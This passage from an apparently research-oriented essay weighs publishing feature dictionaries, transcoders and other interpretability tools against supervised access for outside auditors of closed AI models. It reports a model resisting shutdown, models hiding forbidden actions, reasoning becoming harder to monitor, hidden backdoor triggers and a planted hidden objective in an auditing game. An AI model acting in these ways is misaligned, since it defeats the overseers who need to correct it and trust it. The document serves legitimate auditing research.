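Other researchers were more critical. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values talking to employees because they "help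 you find your blind spots".

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired in October, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but has also seen how its outside investigations work.

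OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". These replies make the restrictions easier to understand in a first trial, but they don't show that the access matches what Altman promised.

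EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to researchers at Nightingale, OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public would learn little about the models from an inconclusive report, though they could learn which kinds of access to demand next time.

These complaints, mainly about people, messages and scope, also apply to a dictionary audit. An auditor would want to ask the engineers why they chose a particular layer, which features they distrust and what earlier versions of the dictionary missed.

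Critics of Anthropic's arrangement have focused on independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says that, by the standards of financial auditing, METR would probably have to step aside because of conflicts of interest.

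Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which addresses one obvious conflict of interest but not friendships or a shared workplace. METR's November assessment disclosed how much Anthropic had removed, which is some evidence that METR can be frank. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't normally dismiss its government supervisors, while METR's access rests on Anthropic's own commitment.

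A broader objection, which applies to both companies, is that access does not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that it produces them. Suppose an embedded evaluator runs a company's dictionary on 10,000 transcripts and finds a feature labelled "deception" active in 200 of them. Unless the evaluator has checked the label and knows how often the feature is active in harmless conversations, they can conclude little from the 2% figure about whether the model deceives people. The evaluator also needs to decide what would count as a failure before looking at the results.

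OpenAI's September principles partly address this by asking assessors to test specific safety claims, each with stated conditions and limits. Apollo, for example, will assess the claim that anyone monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. A dictionary could help the evaluator find cases where features related to concealment are active but the written reasoning contains nothing suspicious. The evaluator could then steer those features to see whether they affect the model's behaviour. Without access to the model's activations, Apollo can compare its reasoning only with its actions and other text.

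Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (reported in EconoTimes). Supervised access compares worst with publication on repeatability.

### Publication and supervised access compared

How supervised access compares with publication depends on whether the company publishes the model's weights as well as the dictionary, and on whether supervised access means using an interface or working inside the company.

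| | Dictionary and weights published | Only the dictionary published | Remote interface | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look? | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | Users the operator approves | A few people the company approves |
| What may they see? | All features and live activations | Matrices, and any labels and sample texts released | The activations or features the operator returns | What the agreement opens, possibly including training data and staff |
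| Who can repeat a finding? | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, for findings that need no activations | Other approved users, while the same model is available | Another team the company admits |
| Who can end the access? | Nobody, once people have copies | Nobody, once people have copies | The operator | The company, within any contract or law |

An auditor of a closed model would learn much more from good supervised access than from the dictionary alone. The auditor could test labels on new text and steer the model. An embedded evaluator could also compare the features with training records and ask staff about them, which outsiders can't do even with an open-weight model if its developer keeps that material private.

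Supervised access would let only a few people examine a dictionary. At one minute per feature, a team of six would need almost 17 years of full-time work to examine the 12 million active features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Automated searches would help, but six people would still try fewer ideas than a whole research field. The team members may also share the same habits, and the company would have approved each of them.

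Findings from supervised access are also harder to check, because a sceptical reader can't try the same feature on another prompt. OpenAI's four groups have different assignments, so one won't necessarily repeat another's experiment. A company could make checking easier by keeping the audited model and its dictionary available for a fixed period and letting a second team recheck important findings.

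A company that supervises access can end it on discovering that an interface is leaking secrets or that a user is abusing it. But ending access also prevents users from repeating experiments through the interface, as happened when Goodfire retired Ember.

A company could combine the two approaches. It could publish a dictionary's labels and harmless sample texts, invite anyone to propose tests, and let embedded evaluators or an approved interface run them. Outsiders would then have some influence over what the evaluators examine, but would still depend on the evaluators for the results. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency, and it plans to keep supporting wider access for other researchers.

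## The case that auditors need other tools

Some researchers think auditors should ask for something other than a feature dictionary, whether the company publishes it or lets auditors use it under supervision. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on SAEs in 2025 after SAEs did badly in practical tests, and Anthropic's team announced in December 2026 that its priorities had shifted. Several newer tools have appeared in the meantime. If governments or the public pressed companies for dictionaries, auditors could be left with a method that its developers no longer favour.

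### Google DeepMind's negative results

The simplest alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe, which tests for a single concept. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the concept is probably present. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so they have to know in advance what they are looking for.

Kramár and other members of the DeepMind team compared SAEs with probes in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tested how well each detected harmful intent in users' prompts, which companies need to do. The hard part was recognising kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The team had expected SAEs to help with this, since a classifier that relies on a few readable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. But probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect,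 even on unfamiliar prompts, and classifiers built from SAE features did worse. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The toy dictionary from the first section shows how this can happen. Its best single-feature approximation of the activation (3, 5) was (3.48, 4.64). Suppose harmful intent lies along the direction (−0.8, 0.6). A probe on the real activation gives −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 0.6, a weak but usable signal. On the rebuilt activation it gives 0, because the dictionary discarded the activation's component along that direction.

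Other tests had similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAEs did no better on 113 classification tasks than logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. All these tests start from a concept that someone has already named, which is where a probe has the greatest advantage.

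### Two teams change direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team moved away from its earlier hope of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and uses whatever method solves them. It regrets judging SAEs in 2024 mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error helped. Auditors should therefore be wary of a company that cites low reconstruction error as proof that its dictionary is useful.

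The researchers recommend trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. An outsider could repeat this through ordinary use of the service if the company also showed them the raw reasoning.

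One commenter on the post criticized the new approach, arguing that the most important breakthroughs rarely start with a plan for how people will use them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that if interpretability has to beat black-box methods on every task, only work that scores well will survive, and that work may not help anyone understand the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team also once aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning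 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

These reasons make access to activations more important, but they don't determine which tool an auditor should use. Anthropic's staff searched Claude Mythos Preview with an SAE as recently as April 2026. The claim that the field is moving away from dictionaries therefore fits DeepMind, which cut back on them because of test results, better than it fits Anthropic.

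### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list, and someone still has to work out what each item means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary sentences instead. Their tool, called an NLA for short, consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a short description, z. The reconstructor, AR, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the original activation, h. Training reduces the squared error:

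L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, giving a higher reward to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it has to rebuild. A plain copy used as the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in its input, so the team first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. The NLAs typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after this stage and 60% to 80% after full training.

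The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the initial training and a penalty for drifting from it were enough to keep the descriptions readable. But the descriptions still contain errors. For example, given a text about a royal dynasty, an NLA might name a king the text never mentions.

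Some errors in NLA descriptions are hard to define. If an NLA described a baking recipe as a text about dogs, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* would call the description implausible but not false, because it might still reflect something in the model's computation. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. With a feature dictionary, an auditor can at least calculate the strength of each feature directly.

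An auditor can test a description by editing it. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, which ended in "rabbit", the NLA's description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is evidence that the description captured some, but not all, of the model's plan.

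### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, uses single tokens to show the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average the Jacobians from many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which they can use to turn any activation from that layer into a list of likely words.

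In a toy example, an activation has two numbers and the lens scores the word "rabbit". Suppose that at one position, a small increase in the first number raises the score by 0.5 times that increase, and a small increase in the second raises it by 0.9 times. At another position, both rates are 0.7. The lens uses the average rates, 0.6 and 0.8, as weights, so the activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If a third, noisy position has rates of −3 and 0.8, the averages become −0.6 and 0.8, and the score falls to 1.4.

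Real lenses have the same problem with noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce it by grouping similar activations, computing a separate Jacobian for each group and learning a weight for each group. In practice, the weighting mostly removes groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, this J++ lens revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They have released their code and lenses.

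The lens is limited to the model's vocabulary. A suspicion that a user is running a fake scenario might appear as "test", but so might a thought about a school exam. An auditor would have to read the surrounding text or use another tool to tell them apart.

### Reading the model's own neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, and built a method for tracing computations through neurons.

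Cammarata, now at Goodfire, went further in October in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls these figures preliminary, and they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job.

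Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix topics started by detecting one thing and expanded from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responds to an arbitrary mixture.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested similar claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

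- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its mixture-of-experts layers, which increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. With the description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage.
- They switched off a neuron and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

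The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is an easy test. A description of a neuron that responds to fraud could pass this test without distinguishing a fraudulent email from a warning about fraud. The 73% figure is more informative, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token. But this figure covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

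Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons do as well as what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The paper describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on what activates the neuron didn't mention John. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

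In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

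### Transcoder features compared with neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's October 2026 study of 13 transcoders is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They counted a transcoder feature as equivalent to a neuron if the directions it reads and writes both had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

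In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, these features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of feature activations. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. These features were far less common in early layers. An auditor who uses a transcoder on the late layers of a large model is therefore often looking at neurons without knowing it.

Neurons did not perform best on every test. When the researchers kept only the strongest neurons for each token, the reduced model predicted text badly until they trained a linear correction for each layer's output. With the correction, its predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were, but this version of the neuron approach needs some training.

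Transcoder features were much better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the feature or neuron that best detected each one. They then checked whether it responded to the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly. The transcoder features responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neurons in almost none. An auditor searching for a hidden trigger phrase would probably do better with a transcoder.

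The neuron findings also leave out much of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs to compress information much more. If that is right, neurons could replace many transcoders, but auditors would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and all those in Qwen-Scope, describe the residual stream.

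### What each tool would mean for release

A company can publish any of these tools for an open-weight model without revealing much, because the weights are already public. Anthropic, for example, has published NLAs for Google's and Meta's models. For a closed model, the tools differ greatly in what they would reveal.

| Tool | What its makers need | What publishing it for a closed model would reveal |
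|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary | Activations | The width of the activations, the features' directions and any labels |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | The width and the direction of one concept |
| Natural language autoencoder | The weights, as a starting point, and activations | An altered copy of the whole model and another of its earlier layers |
| Jacobian lens | The weights, to compute the Jacobians | The width and an averaged summary of how each layer affects the output |
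| Neurons | The weights | Most of the weights, if the release includes the neurons' input and output vectors |

An NLA is the hardest of these to publish. Its verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it explains and is then trained further, so anyone who downloaded a verbaliser for Claude would have a large language model derived from Claude, and could retrain it for other purposes. Releasing only the reconstructor would still expose a large part of the model, because NLAs usually explain a layer in the middle or later. A company could try to train a smaller, unrelated model to describe Claude's activations, but that model would lack the advantage of starting as a copy of Claude.

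Supervised access suits NLAs better. A company could run one on its own servers and return only the descriptions, which an auditor can read without much technical training. The main constraint would be compute. At 200 tokens per description, describing every position in a 100,000-token transcript would take 20 million tokens, so an auditor would have to choose which positions to examine.

An auditor who studies neurons doesn't have to train a dictionary. Two auditors with the same weights will also always be looking at the same neurons, whereas separately trained dictionaries can differ. But nobody can read neurons without access to the running model. Publishing each neuron's input and output weights would amount to publishing the MLP layers, which hold about 80% of the weights in Llama 3.3 70B. A company could publish only descriptions of the neurons, but outsiders couldn't check them, as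 with OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4.

A Jacobian lens would be safer to release for a closed model than an NLA, but an outsider would still have no activations to use it on. Probes and dictionaries have the same limitation. An auditor would therefore gain more from an agreement that grants access to live activations and allows any tool than from one that names sparse autoencoders. The first agreement would also cover better methods developed later.

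### The reply from people who still use dictionaries

Defenders of dictionaries can point out that Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind still consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. They could not have made those discoveries with a probe unless they had first guessed what to train it on. The DeepMind team cut back because it thought SAEs had some use, but not enough to justify the amount of research going into them.

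NLAs can also find unexpected concepts, and they are easier to read. But they invent details, so an auditor needs to check their output with a second method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own case studies with steering, inspection of training data, and graphs that trace a model's computation. A dictionary could also serve as a check because it makes different mistakes.

Researchers are also still improving dictionaries and learning how to use them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced SAEs that work on averages over a whole conversation turn instead of on single tokens, which could suit the long transcripts that auditors have to read. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether steering that feature will change the model's behaviour. Shabalin and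 Piotrowski showed that a change in training can make the remaining transcoder features into combinations of a few neurons with little loss of accuracy, which would tie more of the dictionary to actual parts of the model.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the negative results and less than three weeks after *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy worked on both. The team may have done much of the work on the suite before it changed direction, so the suite's size is a poor measure of the team's confidence in SAEs. But the team could have decided not to release it, and evidently thought other researchers would still find it useful.

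## What a dictionary shows when the model's weights stay secret

An outsider could learn something from a closed model's dictionary even without being able to run the model. Transcoders would show more, but they would also disclose more of the model.

### The missing activation

An SAE's encoder computes feature strengths as f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). A published dictionary supplies everything in this formula except the activation, x. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the strength of "scam email" depends on both of the activation's numbers. An outsider with a new email knows neither number, so the strength could be 0, 5 or 50. The decoder doesn't help, because it takes feature strengths as input.

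Activations from an open model can't replace those of the secret model. The two models may have different widths, and even if the widths match, the same direction will generally represent different things in each. According to *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), *Gemma Scope* has a separate SAE for every layer of a model because a dictionary's features fit only the activations it was trained on.

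### Reading the labels and searching for topics

An outsider can still read the labels and example texts and search them for topics such as bioweapons, deception or safety tests. This shows which concepts the dictionary separates, but not what each feature does. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to computer code that adds numbers. When they raised the feature's activation to five times its highest observed value, Claude answered that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3. Someone with only the label could have guessed that the feature affects how Claude reads code, but could not have tested the guess.

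A feature for a common concept such as deception is weak evidence about a model's behaviour, but a very specific feature is more informative. If an auditor found a feature for one obscure safety test, they would have good reason to ask whether the company had trained the model on that test.

Failing to find a feature proves much less than finding one. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to measure how common a concept must be to get its own feature. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, this was roughly one mention per 12 million tokens.

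A secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour could be far rarer than that. If it appeared once per billion tokens and followed the same pattern, the dictionary would need about a billion working features to have a 50% chance of including it, roughly 80 times as many as Anthropic had.

A model can also represent a concept by combining features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent with the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". A search for "New York City" would find neither feature. And a company may have removed features before releasing the dictionary, as Goodfire did with many harmful ones.

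### Measuring how close two features are

An outsider with the decoder matrix can calculate how similar two features' directions are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. In the toy dictionary, "scam email" at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.8 to the feature at (0, 1) and 0.6 to the one at (1, 0).

Features that lie close together tend to have related meanings. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further out, tourist attractions such as the Isle of Skye. An auditor could also check which features lie near one labelled deception. If its neighbours concerned fiction and card games, the auditor would read the label differently than if they concerned hiding things from supervisors. But closeness doesn't show whether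 the model ever uses two features together.

Counting the features on a topic is less useful. A single "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, although all three described the same model. A high count of weapons features could therefore simply mean that the company trained a large dictionary.

Publishing the directions would also have revealed Claude 3 Sonnet's width. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates it at about 12,000 if the model resembled GPT-3, or about 8,200 if it was closer in size to Llama 70B.

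### Comparing two versions of a model

If a company published a dictionary for each version of its model, outsiders could look for features that appeared, vanished or moved. A new feature for recognising tests, for example, would be worth asking about.

A new feature in a dictionary may reflect only a new training run of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the same SAE trained twice on the same model and data can yield different concepts.

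A company can make the comparison fairer by initializing the second dictionary from the first, as McDougall and colleagues did for the base and chat versions of Gemma 3. It could also publish two separately trained dictionaries for the same version. If 20% of the features in one had no close match in the other, a figure of 22% between versions should not alarm an auditor. Neither step works well for a new model trained from scratch, because its directions may not line up with the old model's, so outsiders would have to compare feature labels instead.

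### Calculating connections between transcoder features

Transcoders reveal more because they describe how one feature affects another. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the model's running total when active. Dunefsky shows that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is

earlier feature's strength × (earlier decoder vector · later encoder vector)

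The dot product in brackets is the same for every text, so anyone with the two transcoders can calculate it. SAEs have no equivalent for a connection that passes through an MLP layer.

Suppose an early feature labelled "asks for a password" has the decoder vector (2, 1), and a later feature labelled "scam email" has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Their connection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the early feature is active at strength 3, it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the input of "scam email". An outsider can calculate the connection from the two vectors but doesn't know how strongly the early feature is active, so they can't calculate the 6.

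An auditor could search a dictionary of millions of features for suspicious connections, such as a strong one from "this is a test" to "refuse the request". To measure a connection in a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers, Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors for all the layers between the two features before taking the dot product.

### What the dot product leaves out

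The calculation covers only the direct route, in which one feature writes something and a later feature reads it at the same token.

Attention heads copy information between tokens and transform it on the way. In the example, the early feature writes 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). Suppose a head swaps the two numbers and passes half of the result to a later token, which receives (1.5, 3). This adds 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.3 to the "scam email" feature at that token. To calculate this, the outsider would need the head's weights and the share it passes on, which depends on the text.

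Many models normalise an activation before each MLP layer, dividing it by the root mean square of its numbers, a measure of their typical size. If other parts of the model have added (0, 5), the activation is (6, 8), and its root mean square is about 7.1. The contribution of 6 then shrinks to about 0.85. If the activation were (60, 80), the same contribution would shrink to about 0.085.

Two features can have a strong connection that never matters because they are never active in the same text, a problem called interference. If a feature for chess openings had the encoder vector (2, 1), the connection to it from "asks for a password" would be 5, compared with 2 for "scam email". Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in a feature that makes a model name a game. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

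To address this, they multiply each connection by the earlier feature's average strength on texts where the later one is active, with more weight on texts where the later one is stronger. If that average is 1.5 for "scam email" and 0 for chess openings, the adjusted connections are 3 and 0. An outsider can't compute these averages because doing so requires running the model on a large body of text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the adjusted connections can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on which texts the researchers used.

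In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied how far anyone can trust the unadjusted numbers. Their model has one layer, no normalisation and 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection only makes predictions worse. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength. Removing the 70% of connections that least affected the output barely worsened the model's predictions, but the researchers identified them by running the model on about 537 million tokens.

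Raw connections are sometimes informative. In the same model, the strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text promoted the pieces that make up Chinese characters, as one would expect. An outsider could treat a strong connection as a lead and use the example texts to judge whether the two features plausibly occur together, but would need the company to confirm the lead.

Dunefsky's tests show how much more a researcher can do with access to the model. In one, without reading any text that activated a feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky worked out that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". But the method used feature strengths on prompts whose text was hidden, the attention heads, and the token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent words or pieces of words at the model's input. A release of transcoders alone would include none of these.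 McDougall and colleagues list finding circuits from single-layer transcoder weights alone as an open problem, even for models whose weights are public.

### Transcoders as partial copies

The drawback of this extra information is that a transcoder approximates the MLP layer it describes, so a company that published one for every layer would disclose an approximation of all the model's MLP layers. Some of Google's transcoders also include a matrix that reproduces the linear part of the layer's behaviour.

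Nobody could run such a release as a language model, since it would lack the attention layers and the embeddings. It would also imitate the MLP layers only roughly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and measured the share of variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoders failed to reproduce. A perfect copy would score 0%, and always guessing the average output would score 100%.

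| Model and transcoder | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small 18-layer model, 10 million features | about 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, best method | 27% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, the older method | 32% | Zhuo and colleagues |

The two groups used different data and settings, so small differences between the rows mean little. The errors also vary by layer, exceeding 40% in layers 15 to 19 when Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features.

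These errors add up when the transcoders replace the model's own layers. This helps explain why even the 18-layer model, which had the lowest error in the table, predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues also changed features and compared the effects in the original model with their method's predictions. The two were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

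A more accurate copy needs many more features. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the error by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. Their transcoder already has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model it partly imitates. A rival that wanted a cheap copy of a closed model would probably do better to train on that model's answers.

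The company's concern is still reasonable, because transcoders reveal something about how every layer transforms its input, and transcoders trained with better methods will reveal more. An auditor wants those same improvements, since a connection calculated from an inaccurate transcoder may not exist in the real model. A company could compromise by publishing transcoders for a few layers, though the auditor could then trace only part of a computation.

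### Three middle options

A company could keep its weights secret and still give outsiders some of what they lack. The table compares three ways of doing this against publishing a dictionary alone.

| | Dictionary only | Dictionary and a feature service | Dictionary and recorded activations | Searchable catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new prompt? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Check a label? | Only against the examples supplied | On any permitted text | On the recorded texts | Only against the examples shown |
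| Measure closeness? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the company lists it |
| Repeat a finding later? | Yes, for findings from the matrices | While the service runs the same model | Yes | Yes, for what the catalogue contains |
| Reveals the model's width? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A service that returns feature values is a limited form of the remote interface described earlier. The auditor could use it to test labels on new prompts, but could steer the model only if the service allowed it.

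If the company returned the strength of every feature, anyone with the published decoder could approximately reconstruct the model's activations. In the simple example, they could turn "scam email: 5" back into the exact activation, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Real dictionaries are less exact, but those for Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variation in activations with fewer than 300 active features per token. The company could make copying harder by returning only the 20 strongest features, rounding the values or keeping the decoder private. However, an auditor who sees only the 20 strongest features would miss a faint sign of suspicion.

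A company could run the model once on a fixed set of texts and publish the recorded activations with the dictionary. Activations from one layer for a million tokens would fit on a laptop. Anyone could then recalculate the feature values, measure how much the dictionary leaves out and train simple probes. With recordings from several layers, they could also calculate the averages needed to filter out interference between transcoder features. If the company recorded two versions of the model on the same texts, outsiders could compare the versions much more reliably than from the dictionaries alone.

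Rare features would be hard to study this way. A feature active on one token in a million would appear about once in the whole set, so an auditor should have a say in which texts are used. The company would reveal the model's width and a sample of its internal activity, though a million tokens is very little for a rival to train on.

Companies should publish feature values only for public texts, because values from private conversations could reveal what was said even if the words are left out. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) found that sparse activations can leak the input they came from. Most of the leakage came from which entries were active, and the exact values added little. The study tested images and biometric data, not language models, but with text, a list of active features labelled with a disease, a town and an employer could identify someone.

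A searchable catalogue is the most cautious option, and it is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic have already published. It gives the auditor leads to follow up without the company releasing the matrices.

A company could make a catalogue more useful at little extra risk. Ameisen and colleagues published pages for thousands of features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. Each page shows public texts that activate the feature at different strengths, from the maximum to near zero, and the words the feature makes more or less likely. Readers can check a label against weak examples as well as strong ones.

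The company could also add information that outsiders would need the weights to calculate. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) worked out which words a feature recognises or promotes by comparing its vectors with the model's word vectors, without running the model on any text. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Removing features that promote a clear set of words usually affected the predicted word much more than removing comparable features that don't. But only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries promote such a set, so the catalogue would still depend on example texts for most features. The company could also list each feature's nearest neighbours and its strongest connections after filtering out interference. It could do this without publishing the vectors, but outsiders would have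 to trust the results.

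## Whether dictionaries help auditors find hidden problems

Researchers can test an auditing tool by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it. Feature dictionaries have helped in some of these tests. But in AuditBench, which has 56 flawed models, an AI auditor found more flaws by varying its prompts than by reading features. It used the dictionary Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B, so the result is fairly direct evidence of how much a published dictionary helps outsiders.

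### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks and colleagues had given a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret objective of doing whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. Reward models automatically score answers during training, and their scores can be biased.

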